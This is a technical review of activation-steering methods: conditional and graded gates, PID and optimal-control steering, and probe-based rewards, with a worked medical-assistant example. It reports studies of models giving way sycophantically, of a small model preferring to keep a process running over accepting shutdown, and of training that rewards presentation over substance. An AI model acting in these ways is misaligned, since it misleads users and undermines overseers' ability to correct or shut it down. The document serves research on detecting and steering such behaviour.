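Lee and colleagues call their 2024 gate for harmful requests conditional activation steering (CAST). Its stored pattern is a condition vector c, which is never added to the residual stream. To find c, they run harmful and harmless prompts through the model and average the activations over all the tokens of each prompt. They then centre these averages and take the direction along which the averages vary most.

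When a new prompt arrives, CAST projects its activation h onto c, keeping only the part of h that lies along c. The score is the cosine of the angle between h and this projection. Suppose c = (1, 0) and the threshold is 0.5. The activation (3, 4) has length 5 and its projection is (3, 0), so it scores 3/5 = 0.6 and CAST adds αv. The activation (1, 4) has length 4.12 and scores 1/4.12 = 0.24, so CAST doesn't change it. The score doesn't depend on the length of h or on whether h points toward or away from c, so (6, 8) and (−3, 4) also score 0.6.

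Harmful prompts may score above the threshold at one layer and below it at another. Lee and colleagues therefore search over every combination of layer, threshold and side, and keep the one that best balances missed harmful prompts against false alarms. For the model Hermes 2 Pro, this led them to use layer 7 and steer whenever the score fell below 0.048. Once the condition holds, CAST adds the vector at every later step of the reply.

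On new prompts, the gate raised Hermes 2 Pro's refusals of harmful requests from 19.3% to 83.3%, while refusals of harmless ones rose only from 1.0% to 2.4%. For Qwen 1.5 Chat, refusals of harmful requests rose from 45.8% to 90.7%, and refusals of harmless ones from zero to 2.2%. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in all seven models they tested.

Engineers can also join conditions with "or", for example to refuse both hate speech and requests for legal opinions. Reversing the comparison restricts a model to one subject, such as health, by making it refuse everything else. This restriction worked better for subjects whose prompts differed more in meaning from all the others. Conditional steering may therefore work less well for the medical assistant, because a bare objection and a reasoned objection to the same drug warning are very close in meaning.

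### The failure on mathematics

Sheng and colleagues tested CAST on two sets of mathematics problems, and all three of their models scored 0% on both. Without steering, the models solved 79% to 96% of the easier set and 44% to 67% of the harder one. They think the gate classified the problems as malicious prompts and triggered refusals. Yet with the same gate, Llama still answered 90.0% of the alarming but safe questions in XSTest, which look much more like harmful requests than mathematics problems do.

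A likely reason is that a threshold puts every possible activation on one side or the other, while the training examples only determine where the boundary runs between two groups. If a mathematics problem resembles neither group, the side it falls on is largely arbitrary. Lee and colleagues drew their harmless prompts from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions, and tested for false refusals on more Alpaca prompts, so their low rates apply to prompts like those used to set the gate.

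CAST can avoid these failures. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026) used it to reduce toxic text, accepting only settings that reduced the model's fluency slightly and its MMLU score by at most 3%. With those settings, CAST cut Qwen 2.5 7B's toxicity from 29.4% to 11.1% and left its MMLU accuracy unchanged at about 74%. Checking performance on unrelated tasks while choosing the settings seems to prevent the worst failures.

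The choice of negative examples matters just as much. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues distinguish target examples, which show the behaviour to steer towards, from control examples, which steering should leave alone. The same texts can serve as both if the target is broad, such as any text that isn't toxic, but a narrow target, such as a refusal, needs separate and much more varied controls. In one demonstration, they steered a model away from mentioning bananas, and paired a sentence about the banana plant's scientific name with one about the cat's. Pairs like this make the gate respond to the subject of a sentence instead of its form.

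A gate needs examples of near misses and a wide sample of ordinary work, including mathematics, code, translation and long documents. This matters in practice for the medical assistant because working out a child's dose from body weight is a mathematics problem.

Sheng and colleagues' own method replaces the gate and the vector with a matrix Δ, so that

h′ = h + λΔh

where λ is the steering strength. They choose Δ so that Δh is close to zero for harmless prompts and close to the refusal vector r for harmful ones. Suppose activations had two numbers, and the second was always 0 for harmless prompts and 2 for harmful ones. A matrix that multiplied r by half the second number would do exactly this. Real activations vary at least slightly in every direction, so the method treats the directions in which harmless prompts vary least as if they didn't vary at all.

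With this method, Llama solved 84% of the easier mathematics problems, compared with 81% unsteered, and resisted 91.9% of the attacks, compared with 80.6% under CAST. The protection still depends on how well the harmless examples cover what users ask. The matrix is also large, with about 16.8 million entries for activations of 4,096 numbers, and Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues argue that it can easily overfit when examples are scarce.

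### Grading the strength

A threshold treats scores of 0.49 and 0.51 as opposites. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues instead train a probe at each layer and use its probability g to scale the steering:

h′ = h + gαv

With α = 2, a token with g = 0.9 gets 1.8v, and one with g = 0.1 gets 0.2v. The model recomputes g for every token, so steering can strengthen halfway through a sentence as the text turns toxic. The gate doesn't depend on how v was built, so an engineer can add it to an existing vector.

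The researchers trained the probe on only 32 toxic and 32 control sentences. Nobody had labelled which words made a sentence toxic, so they averaged the activations over each sentence. Each average contained thousands of numbers, and with only 64 examples, a probe can separate the two groups by chance, so they first compressed each average to five numbers.

All methods were held to the same limits on lost fluency and knowledge. On Qwen 2.5 7B, a constant averaged vector reduced toxicity to 14.2%, and the graded gate reduced it to 9.8%. On Gemma 2 2B, toxicity was 18.5% without steering, 4.5% with the constant vector and 3.5% with the graded gate. CAST reduced it only to 14.1%, so steering with a poor gate can be less effective than steering without a gate.

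If the probe learns nothing useful, g stays near 0.5 and the model gets about half the steering everywhere. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues count this as an advantage because the result is no worse than ordinary steering. For the medical assistant, where ordinary steering is the problem, skipping any layer whose probe is inaccurate would be safer, as they did in the banana experiment with a cut-off at 75% accuracy.

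### Choosing which numbers to change

All these gates limit when the model is steered, but the steering still changes nearly every number in the activation. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026) argue in *GAPS* that some of these changes disturb the model for no benefit, because some numbers carry no information about the behaviour and others may already have a value typical of good text.

They add two gates for individual numbers. The separability gate, computed once, keeps a number only if its values differ reliably between wanted and unwanted examples. They measure this by the chance that a random unwanted example has a higher value than a random wanted one, where 0.5 means no information. With 700 examples of each kind, the gate keeps a number when this chance is below 0.39 or above 0.61.

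The posterior gate determines at each token whether to steer a number. It models the number's values in each kind of text as a bell curve, and allows steering only if the current value is more likely under the curve for unwanted text. Suppose a number averages 2 in toxic text and 0 in other text, with equal spread. The gate would allow steering at 1.6 but not at 0.3.

On Gemma 3 4B, 6.52% of continuations were toxic without steering and 3.52% with the graded gate alone. Adding the separability gate reduced this to 2.06%, adding the posterior gate to 1.26%, and adding both to 0.48%. On the smaller Qwen 3 1.7B, the posterior gate did better without the separability gate (1.86%) than with it (2.32%). A number's current value therefore seems to matter more than whether the number can carry the behaviour. The gains were smaller for removing a topic such as football. On Gemma, mentions fell to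 68% of their unsteered level with the graded gate alone and to 53% with all three gates.

### Switching off on unfamiliar prompts

An activation can point in the unwanted direction and still be far from every example used to build the vector. Neither a threshold nor a probe detects this. Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, add a support gate that does. It gives each prompt an unfamiliarity score, which is low when the activation is close to the examples, and compares this with the scores of held-out prompts of the expected kind. If r is the share of those prompts that are more familiar than the new one, then

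g = min(1, (1 − r)/(1 − p))

where p sets the point at which steering starts to fade. With p = 0.9, a prompt less familiar than 80% of the reference prompts gets full steering. At 95% it gets half, and a prompt less familiar than all of them gets none. The model computes this once, at the last token of the prompt, and uses the result throughout the reply.

Dalili and colleagues built steering from TruthfulQA and then tested the models on school mathematics and MMLU. Several earlier methods greatly reduced accuracy on these tests, especially with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, while the method with the support gate kept accuracy close to that of the unsteered models. They also made a simpler gate that measures the distance to the nearest unwanted examples and can be added to other methods. On Llama, this gate restored nearly unsteered accuracy on both tests for four steering methods, but it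 lowered the TruthfulQA score, which combines truthfulness and informativeness, by 1.8 to 4.5 percentage points.

If such a gate failed to recognize an objection because of its unusual phrasing, the medical assistant would respond unsteered and might give way too easily. But a vector built for arguments wouldn't distort the assistant's replies to questions the developers never anticipated. This is a good tradeoff if the unsteered model is already reasonably reliable.

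### Learning the gate and combining behaviours

The gates above mostly learn from labelled contexts, so someone has to decide which texts call for steering. Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, train gates on the replies that the model should write. At each layer, the gate computes a strength from the current activation and applies it to a fixed direction d:

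α = w · h + b

h′ = h + αd

The direction d is a difference of means, scaled to length 1, and training adjusts only w and b. α is unbounded, so it can be large or negative. For example, with w = (0.5, −1) and b = 1, the activation (2, 1) gives α = 1 and the activation (2, 3) gives α = −1, so the same gate adds the vector in the first context and subtracts it in the second. Gurgurov and colleagues put gates at every layer, because later layers can undo a change made earlier.

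Training makes the example replies more probable. With that aim alone, the gates can shrink towards zero and barely steer, so the loss includes an anchor penalty:

L = CE + λ · mean of (α − α*)²

CE (cross-entropy) is the average negative log-probability of the tokens in the example replies. α* is the constant strength that worked best for the model, and here λ is the weight of the penalty. If α* is 4 and the gate outputs 6 and 1 at two tokens, the squared gaps are 4 and 9, their mean is 6.5, and the penalty is 6.5λ. The gate can depart from α* only where this makes the example replies sufficiently more probable. Removing the penalty made results substantially worse. With it, the gates beat constant steering of single behaviours on all nine models, by 1.3 to 21.9 points.

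Combining behaviours is harder. The simplest approach adds all the steering terms, but a gate trained alone has never received activations changed by another vector. Joint training starts from the separately trained gates and trains them further with both active, on replies that show both behaviours.

Gurgurov and colleagues paired nine languages with 14 behaviours, such as being formal, informal, funny or serious, making 126 combinations. The score is a harmonic mean of ratings for the language, the behaviour and, where it isn't already covered, relevance to the question, so a model can't score well by answering in fluent Arabic but ignoring the question.

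| Method | English | Arabic | Average over nine languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant steering | 70.6 | 26.5 | 49.6 |
| Separately trained gates | 71.2 | 57.7 | 64.8 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 73.3 | 69.2 | 72.4 |
| Second gate trained with the first one fixed | 81.8 | 74.2 | 78.3 |
| Jointly trained gates | 82.5 | 79.7 | 82.5 |

Joint gates also scored at least 80 on every model when they combined three behaviours. The comparison with prompting somewhat favours the gates, because they were trained on examples of each exact combination, while prompting used no such examples.

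The two directions in a pair are usually nearly perpendicular, so the vectors themselves overlap little. The difficulty comes from how the interventions interact as they pass through the model. On Llama 3.1 8B, joint training made the gates act more strongly at the same moments, but they had the same sign only 39% of the time, down from 71%. The gates had learned to adjust for each other, which they cannot do when trained separately.

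The steered models still lost some general knowledge. Across four tests on two Llama models, average accuracy was 70.7% without steering, 68.1% with one gate, 63.9% with two joint gates and 41.6% with two constant vectors. Joint gates avoid most of the damage that constant vectors do, but a loss of almost seven percentage points is serious for an assistant that gives medical facts.

The medical assistant needs a combination of this sort when a user objects and asks for a friendlier tone in the same message. Its training replies to such messages should be friendly and keep the warning about bleeding. In the language experiments, the behaviour test prompts all called for the behaviours, so the gates mainly had to learn how strongly to steer. The assistant's gates must also learn when not to steer, so the training data needs replies to reasoned objections, and for those the anchor should pull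 α towards zero instead of α*.

### Recognising a reasoned objection

The assistant's firmness gate should open only when a user objects without offering new information that bears on the answer. Agreement with the user should not be the signal, because agreement is often correct.

Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, shows the problem with a constant vector that steers Llama 3 8B from agreement towards disagreement. Buchan presented both sides of 25 topics, such as cats against dogs. On topics where the model had agreed with whichever side the user took, its agreement fell by 89%. But its agreement with established facts, such as the Earth being round, also fell, by 14%. The vector affected both kinds of agreement even though their activations were in clearly different regions. A gate could use that difference because it only has to read the activation.

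A gate's effectiveness also depends on its layer. In some layers of a Qwen model, *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* found that activations distinguished agreement from disagreement but did not yet separate genuine from sycophantic agreement. A gate placed there would steer against both kinds of agreement, as a constant vector does. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) suggests a better procedure. It treats changes from a correct answer to a wrong one separately from changes in the other direction, and finds where a linear probe detects the harmful kind before choosing where to steer.

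It may still be hard to tell from the model's own tendency to change its answer whether it is giving way to pressure or updating on evidence. Ma and colleagues found that the two rely on many of the same neurons and attention heads, and that their steering directions partly overlap. Removing the shared part made steering only modestly more selective, and the gain varied between models. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) did not find a usable direction for giving way. A gate probably has a better chance if it reads the user's message, because any new evidence is already there before the model starts to reply.

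A probe trained only on the obvious examples could do well by measuring length, because bare objections are usually short and reasoned ones tend to be long and full of numbers. The gate's training data should therefore include a long message that gives no reason, such as a paragraph about the user's years as a nurse, and a short one that does, such as five words saying that the box lists paracetamol. It should also include true facts that have nothing to do with the question. The controls should cover requests about tone, new questions and dose calculations.

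One possible design multiplies three gates:

strength = α × P(objection) × P(no new evidence) × g

where each P is a probe's probability and g is the support gate. Take α = 1 and g = 1, with invented probabilities. A user who only says the warning sounds wrong might score 0.95 × 0.9, for a strength of 0.86. A user who copies out the ingredients might score 0.95 × 0.1, which is about 0.10, and a request for two friendly sentences might score 0.05 × 0.9, or about 0.05. None of the gates above had to make this distinction, so developers would have to measure both the cave rate and the correction rate before relying on it.

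The assistant should also recompute the gate for every user message. A user may object without a reason, get a firm reply, and then read the box. If steering stayed on after the first objection, the assistant would resist the evidence that its reply had prompted the user to find.

Even an accurate gate would only detect whether the user has given a reason. It would turn steering off when the user gives a plausible but false reason, leaving the unsteered model to evaluate it. It would also turn steering on when the user correctly doubts an answer without saying why, which would make the assistant firmer about its mistake. The replies used to build the firmness vector should therefore show the assistant rechecking its answer before defending it.

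## Correcting the intervention from measured error

A gate can turn steering on at the right moment and still apply the wrong amount, because a strength chosen in advance may be too weak for one reply and too strong for another. A feedback controller instead measures how far the activations are from their target, makes a correction that depends on the gap, and measures again.

### Target, error and correction

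Suppose the target temperature for a room is 20 degrees and the measured state, read from a thermometer, is 17. The error is 3 degrees, and the correction is the heat the controller adds in response.

Proportional control multiplies the current error by a fixed number, the gain. With a target of 20 degrees and a gain of 1 kilowatt per degree, the heater supplies 3 kilowatts at 17 degrees. If the room steadily loses 2 kilowatts through its walls, it warms until the heater supplies 2 kilowatts, at 18 degrees. It can't settle at 20, because the error there would be zero, the heater would be off and the room would cool. A gain of 4 would shrink the lasting error to half a degree, but no gain removes it, and a very high gain makes the temperature swing around the target.

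An integral term adds a multiple of the sum of past errors. While the room is too cold, the sum keeps growing, until this term alone supplies the 2 kilowatts and the error can be zero with the heater on. This term can make the room overshoot the target, because the sum shrinks only while the room is too warm. A derivative term adds a multiple of the latest change in the error. If the error is falling fast, the change is negative, so this term lowers the heater's power before the room reaches the target. A controller with all three terms is called a PID controller. Nicolas Minorsky analysed such controllers in 1922 for the automatic steering of ships.

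### PID steering

*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) applies feedback control to a language model by treating its layers as steps in time. The target at each layer is the mean activation for texts with the wanted property, and the measured state is the mean for texts without it, so the error e is the usual difference of means. Ordinary steering adds a fixed multiple of this error, αe, so it is proportional control with gain α.

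That label fits only loosely when the vectors are measured on an unsteered model, because the error at layer 12, for example, doesn't include the effect of steering at layer 11. An earlier method, Mean-AcT, includes this effect by adding each layer's correction to the unwanted examples before measuring the error at the next layer.

Proportional steering leaves a lasting error for the same reason as the heater. Nguyen and colleagues approximate the change in the error from one layer to the next as

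eₖ₊₁ = A(eₖ − uₖ) + w

Here u is the correction, A describes how the layer stretches or shrinks the error left after correction, and w is a disturbance that arises because a layer transforms each text slightly differently, so a correction based on averages never fits exactly. If A and w are single numbers, with A = 0.8 and w = 0.6, a proportional gain of 0.5 makes the error settle at 1, because 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) + 0.6 = 1. Even a gain of 1, which cancels the whole measured error at every layer, leaves an error of 0.6. Holding the error at zero would require a constant correction of 0.75, but a proportional controller gives no correction when the error is zero.

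PID steering supplies the missing correction from the errors at earlier layers:

uₖ = K_p eₖ + K_i (e₀ + … + eₖ₋₁) + K_d (eₖ − eₖ₋₁)

The sum stops at the layer before the current one. Suppose the errors at three successive layers are 4, 3 and 2.5, and the gains are K_p = 1, K_i = 0.05 and K_d = 0.01. The correction at the third layer is

2.5 + 0.05 × (4 + 3) + 0.01 × (2.5 − 3) = 2.5 + 0.35 − 0.005 = 2.845

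In a real model each error is a vector, and the same sum applies to every number in it.

Nguyen and colleagues tracked the error through a randomly initialised 150-layer model and Qwen2.5-3B. With proportional steering, the error levelled off above zero. Adding the integral term brought it close to zero after a large overshoot, and adding the derivative term made the overshoot much smaller.

### What the stability results assume

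In this analysis, a controller is stable if its starting error dies away and its remaining error stays bounded as long as the disturbance does. The results assume that each layer is roughly linear near the wanted activations, that no layer stretches an error by more than a factor of M, that the gains are the same at every layer, and that the disturbance, which includes the inaccuracy of the linear approximation, is bounded. The proportional gain (K_p) must be within 1/M of 1, and the integral (K_i) and derivative gains must be small enough. For Gemma-2-2B with K_p = 1, Nguyen and colleagues put the limit on K_i at 0.1355.

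Even under these assumptions, the integral term cancels only the part of the disturbance that some correction could have produced. The results also describe where the average error ends up after many layers, but Gemma-2-2B has only 26. They give no guarantee about any single prompt or about the text the model writes.

The published proof for the integral term also contains a mistake. The proof replaces vectors with their lengths, which loses the minus sign that makes accumulated error counteract current error, and it reaches the stated condition only through a sign error in a quadratic equation. With the sign corrected, the bound on the error grows from layer to layer. The condition ensures stability when the error is a single number and all layers behave alike. It may also ensure stability more generally, but the proof doesn't show this. The proof for the full PID controller relies on the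 same result.

### The toxicity experiment

Nguyen and colleagues had two models continue 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings for testing models for toxic language, and scored the continuations with a classifier. The table gives averages over ten runs, with MMLU as the test of general knowledge.

| Steering | Gemma-2-2B toxicity (%) | Gemma-2-2B MMLU | Llama 3 8B toxicity (%) | Llama 3 8B MMLU |
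|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.17 ± 0.32 | 53.10 | 5.80 | 65.30 |
| Mean-AcT, measured on the unsteered model | 1.12 ± 0.23 | 51.74 | 1.78 ± 0.33 | 64.35 |
| Mean-AcT, measured layer by layer | 0.68 ± 0.21 | 51.80 | 1.21 ± 0.41 | 64.22 |
| PID | 0.51 ± 0.21 | 51.30 | 0.72 ± 0.49 | 64.50 |

PID steering had the lowest toxicity on both models, followed by layer-by-layer Mean-AcT, but their error ranges overlap. A large judge model found more toxicity in every method's output. On Gemma, it rated 3.40% of PID continuations and 3.70% of Mean-AcT continuations as toxic, with error ranges that don't overlap, so PID probably has a small advantage.

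Most of the improvement came from simpler steps. On Gemma, plain averaging reduced toxicity by about 3 percentage points. Measuring layer by layer reduced it by another 0.44 points, and the integral and derivative terms together by 0.17. When Nguyen and colleagues varied the gains, toxicity fell sharply as the integral gain K_i rose from 0 to 0.05, then levelled off.

Gemma's MMLU score fell by 1.8 points, slightly more than with Mean-AcT. Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well, rose from 13.98 to 15.22 on Wikipedia sentences.

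### A loop that closes before anyone uses the model

Every error in the PID formula is an average over a training dataset. Nguyen and colleagues compute the steering vectors from these averages in advance and add the same vectors for every prompt. The feedback loop runs from layer to layer only while they are computing the vectors.

Nguyen and colleagues call their design closed-loop, which is true of the construction. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, call it effectively open-loop, because it uses no measurements of the prompt it is steering. Their own method measures the current activation h at every layer and applies

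u = (s* − v · h) Kv

where v is the layer's difference of means scaled to length 1, s* is the target for v · h, and K is a matrix. If K leaves v unchanged and the target is 3, a prompt that measures 1 gets 2v, a prompt that measures 3 gets nothing, and a prompt that measures 4 gets −v.

Skifstad and colleagues compute K in advance from how each layer transforms small changes in its input. They choose K to balance the distance from the target against the size of the intervention, accounting for how later layers will transform each correction. Computing K in advance works because each layer transforms small changes in much the same way for different prompts, so the same matrices can be used for all of them.

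The target at each layer is still the same for every prompt. If the target represented firmness, the controller would make the medical assistant equally firm whether or not the user gave a good reason. The assistant would still need a gate to set the target or switch the controller off.

### Controllers that run during the task

Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, measure the activation at each token and use the result to decide how often to steer. The vector and its strength stay fixed. The error e is how far the current token falls short of a target alignment with the wanted behaviour, and a running average ē keeps a fading record of earlier errors:

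ē_new = (1 − β)ē_old + βe

probability of steering = p₀ + K_p e + K_i ē_new

The controller limits the result to between 0 and 1. Suppose β = 0.2, p₀ = 0.2, K_p = 0.1 and K_i = 0.3. If the text has been on target and one token falls short by 1, ē becomes 0.2 and the probability of steering is 0.36. If every token falls short by 1, ē approaches 1 and the probability approaches 0.6, so the controller steers more often when the error persists.

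The fading average doesn't remove the lasting error the way a true sum can. When the error is constant, the average equals it, so the integral term acts as extra proportional gain. Eshraghi and colleagues prove that, in their linear model of steering, the term reduces the lasting error without eliminating it.

Their controller got 89–92% of the full effect on two emotions, fear and sadness, by steering about half the tokens. Steering Gemma 2 2B away from toxicity at every token raised the perplexity of its answers to ordinary instructions from 23.0 to 41.2, while the controller, steering half the tokens, raised it only to 23.9. Steering a random half of the tokens gave 30.2, so most of the benefit comes from steering fewer tokens. A simpler rule with no memory, which steers the least aligned tokens, gave 24.5, so choosing the tokens well accounts for nearly all the rest. Memory helped most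 when the controller could steer only a small share of tokens.

Developers should reset the average at every user message, for the same reason they should recompute a gate. Otherwise, error from the medical assistant's reply to an unsupported objection would carry over into its reply to real evidence.

A controller can also measure behaviour outside the model. In *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026) steered OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. They did this through ten neurons associated with words such as "up" and "forward". At each timestep of a simulated task, a PID controller measured the arm's height or speed, compared it with a target and set those neurons' activations to a value between 0 and 20.

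Across four sets of tasks, the unsteered robot succeeded 71.37% of the time. Fixing the activations at 20 reduced success to 27.37% when steering height and 1.8% when steering speed. With the PID controller, success was 71% for height and 72.5% for speed. Babu and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a separate controller for each task, rewarding it for both completing the task and following the steering. With this controller, success was 73.88% for height and 76.12% for speed.

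The PID controller preserved success on these tasks largely because it barely changed the behaviour. Across the four sets, the arm averaged 14.24 centimetres per second without steering and 14.26 with it, against a target of 30, and its average height didn't rise. A weak fixed activation of 5 did about as well, with a speed of 14.40 and 71.6% success. On a second benchmark of pick-and-place tasks, the controller raised the speed from 16.93 to 18.90 and the success rate from 40% to 45.8%. The strong fixed setting reached 25.18 but succeeded only 14.9% of the time. The second benchmark is better evidence for run-time control, though the effect is modest.

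### The smallest strength that works

Using the weakest intervention that achieves the aim can also limit side effects. *RAPTOR* (2026) calculates the smallest strength at each layer that brings a probe's probability to a target such as 0.9999, and adds nothing if the activation already meets the target. For a probe of the form σ(w · h + b), that target requires w · h + b to be about 9.21. If this value starts at 1.21 and each unit of strength adds 2, the required strength is 4. The calculation takes little compute, but it guarantees a change in the probe's output, not in the model's behaviour.

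Testing the model's answer avoids this problem. In *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, Davaripour (2026) gave a small model invented scenarios in which it chose between accepting a shutdown and keeping a process running. If a classifier detected a shutdown scenario and the model preferred to keep the process running, the procedure tried five steering strengths, from 1% to 20% of the activation's length. It kept the smallest one that switched the answer to accepting shutdown. The combined probability of the two valid answers also had to stay at or above 0.5 and fall by no more than 0.02, so that a strength couldn't pass by making the model incoherent. If all five strengths failed, the procedure kept the original answer.

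The rule changed only 2 of 84 eligible cases in the held-out test and none of the 192 control cases, even though the classifier wrongly flagged some controls. The control result is weaker evidence of selectivity than it appears, because those questions had no shutdown answer to switch to. In both successful cases, the model already accepted shutdown when the two options appeared in the opposite order, so steering may have worked only on answers that were already close to changing. Davaripour suggests that one direction may not capture every kind of shutdown response.

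Such a rule takes more work to apply to free-text replies, because each steering strength requires generating a new reply and judging it. *Agent MechSuits* (2026) uses a language model to compare an agent's outputs at several strengths, rate their safety and usefulness, and adjust the strength.

For the medical assistant, the procedure could start with the unsteered reply and try increasingly strong steering only if that reply drops the bleeding warning when the user merely objects. It would accept the first reply that keeps the warning, reads well and follows the user's wishes on tone. The judge would need the whole conversation and a reliable medical reference so that it didn't reward the assistant for defending a mistake. If every strength failed, a fixed message that repeats the warning and suggests asking a pharmacist would be safer than falling back on the unsteered reply, as Davaripour's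 rule does, because that reply dropped the warning.

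## Rewarding a model for what its activations show

The controllers above correct a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. Feedback training changes the weights, but it usually scores only the text of an answer, and a model can often raise that score without improving what the reviewers cared about. Developers can also base part of the score on the activations that produced the text.

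### What ordinary feedback training changes

Comparing billions of weights before and after training reveals little about what a model has learned. Researchers therefore translate its activations into features that people can label, using a sparse autoencoder, as Bohacek and colleagues did for sycophancy. Its encoder turns an activation h into a long list of feature strengths f₁, f₂ and so on, most of them zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up one fixed direction d for each feature, plus a constant b:

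ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

Training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty on the total strength:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + c(f₁ + f₂ + …)

Suppose h = (3, 4), b is zero and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Strengths of 3 and 4 on the first two directions rebuild h exactly, with a penalty of 7c. A strength of 5 on the third direction also rebuilds h exactly, with a penalty of 5c, so training favours the single feature. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

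In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) used preference optimisation to learn how to steer such features. They froze two Gemma 2 models and trained a small adapter at one layer. For each token, the adapter uses the activation to determine which features to strengthen or weaken. On the 9-billion-parameter model, the adapter reduced the preference loss from 6.09 to 2.46, slightly below the 2.74 of a model fully fine-tuned with the same method.

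An automated classifier sorted the features by their labels into groups that included style (such as lists, punctuation and markup) and alignment (honesty, safety and ethics). On the larger model, the adapter raised the share of style features among the active ones by 256% and cut the share of alignment features by 54%. To find out which changes mattered, Ferrao and colleagues switched off the adapter's control of each group in turn. The loss rose from 2.46 to 3.21 without control of the style features, but only to 2.67 without control of the alignment features, even though the alignment group was larger. The difference was greater on the 2-billion-parameter model, where the loss rose from 2.58 to 5.12 without control of the style features and to 2.63 without control of the alignment features.

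The adapter is an imperfect stand-in for ordinary fine-tuning because it badly damaged the models. The larger model solved 75.7% of school maths problems before adapter training and none afterwards, and its answers to general instructions became largely incoherent. The fully fine-tuned version solved 77.8% of the maths problems. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the preference data, which a model can largely satisfy through presentation, than about what full fine-tuning does with it. When Ferrao and colleagues trained new adapters that couldn't change style features, truthfulness scores rose by 4.0 points on the smaller model and 0.7 on the larger.

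*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examined ordinary training of the weights. Separately trained autoencoders number their features arbitrarily, so feature 500 in one trained on the original model has no connection to feature 500 in one trained on a later version. Du and colleagues avoided this problem by training one autoencoder per layer on activations pooled from the original model and its later versions. They then followed each feature through 13 versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model as it learned to solve maths problems.

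The changes were small and gradual. Most of the change was in about ten features. The largest shift at layer 27 was more than four times the largest at layer 6. Training strengthened features for arithmetic signs, the edges of formulas, paragraph breaks and the start of a new step. It weakened features for the objects and units in the problems.

The scores showed the same pattern. The share of answers in the required format rose from 9.2% to 53.3%, and the share that were also correct rose from 5.0% to 17.5%, but accuracy regardless of format changed much less. Du and colleagues then added the strengthened features to the original model as a steering vector, which raised the share in the required format to 60.0% and the share that were also correct to 19.2%. They estimated that steering recovered around 80% of the training gain overall. Another 2,000 training steps improved reasoning somewhat,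 raising accuracy regardless of format from 30.0% to 40.8%.

Both studies used small models, and a maths reward that depends on format will teach format. Still, the studies suggest that training a model on scores for its text changes presentation first. If reviewers chose between the medical assistant's replies, the assistant might learn to lay out its warning about bleeding more neatly before it learned to keep the warning under pressure.

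### A penalty on sycophantic activations

An early attempt to put an internal reading into the reward concerned sycophancy. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, started from the problem that reward models can themselves favour agreement with the user. They trained a probe on a reward model's activations to distinguish sycophantic answers from others. The probe's score S is positive for sycophantic answers and negative for the rest, and they subtracted a multiple of it from the original reward R:

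new reward = R − λS

Suppose one reply has a reward of 2.0 and a sycophancy score of 2, and another has a reward of 1.6 and a sycophancy score of −1. With λ = 0.3, their new rewards are 1.4 and 1.9, so the second reply now has the higher reward. Papadatos and Freedman chose λ so that the penalty varied three quarters as much between replies as the original reward did.

They tested the new reward with best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N replies and the system keeps the one with the highest reward. The model commented on 300 poems after the user said they really liked or really disliked the poem. They measured how much more often the comments became more positive when the user said they liked the poem than when the user said they disliked it. As N increased towards 32, this gap grew with the original reward and shrank with the penalty.

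The test concerned praise for poems, so it provides little evidence about whether a model would stick to a correct medical fact. It was also a mild test of the probe, because best-of-N sampling only selects from what the model already writes. The model's weights were not updated, so it had no chance to learn to get a low sycophancy score while still flattering the user.

### Feature rewards, step by step

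In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) did update the weights. Their method, reinforcement learning from feature rewards, trains a model to deal with its own hallucinations, which are false or unsupported claims it presents as fact. Checking such claims normally takes a person or a large model with web search, and reinforcement learning needs millions of checks.

The researchers did the expensive checking once, to train probes. Gemma 3 12B answered about 20,000 prompts that called for detailed facts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro used web search to check nearly 5 million claims in the answers. It rated 65% of the claims as supported and 23% as unsupported, and could not settle the rest. Gemma then tried to repair the unsupported claims, and Gemini graded the attempts. Only 15% of the attempted corrections succeeded, while 69% of the retractions properly withdrew the mistake.

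With four probes trained on these labels, each round of reinforcement learning has four steps.

1. Find doubtful claims. The model answers a prompt. One probe marks where each factual claim begins and ends, and a second estimates the probability that the claim is a hallucination. The system flags claims at 0.7 or above.
2. Respond to each flagged claim. In a separate context, the model learns that a grader has questioned the claim. It chooses to keep, retract or correct it, and writes a short continuation of the answer that does so. The system collects 32 responses for each claim.
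3. Score the responses. A copy of the original model, with its weights frozen, reads each response. A probe on the copy's activations estimates the probability p that the response resolved the mistake. There is one probe for corrections and one for retractions.
4. Update the weights. Training makes responses that score above the average for their claim more likely and the others less likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model's earlier behaviour.

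Retractions are easier than corrections, so a model rewarded equally for both might retract everything. The reward for a correction is essentially p, limited to between 0.1 and 0.95. For a retraction it is

0.65 × (p − λ)

with the same limits on the part in brackets. The system raises λ whenever retractions exceed 40% of the valid responses and lowers it when they fall short. If p is 0.9 and λ is 0.1, a correction earns 0.9 and a retraction earns 0.52. The frozen model also judges the text. An unreadable response earns −0.2, and a vague one earns nothing, as does a response that keeps the claim.

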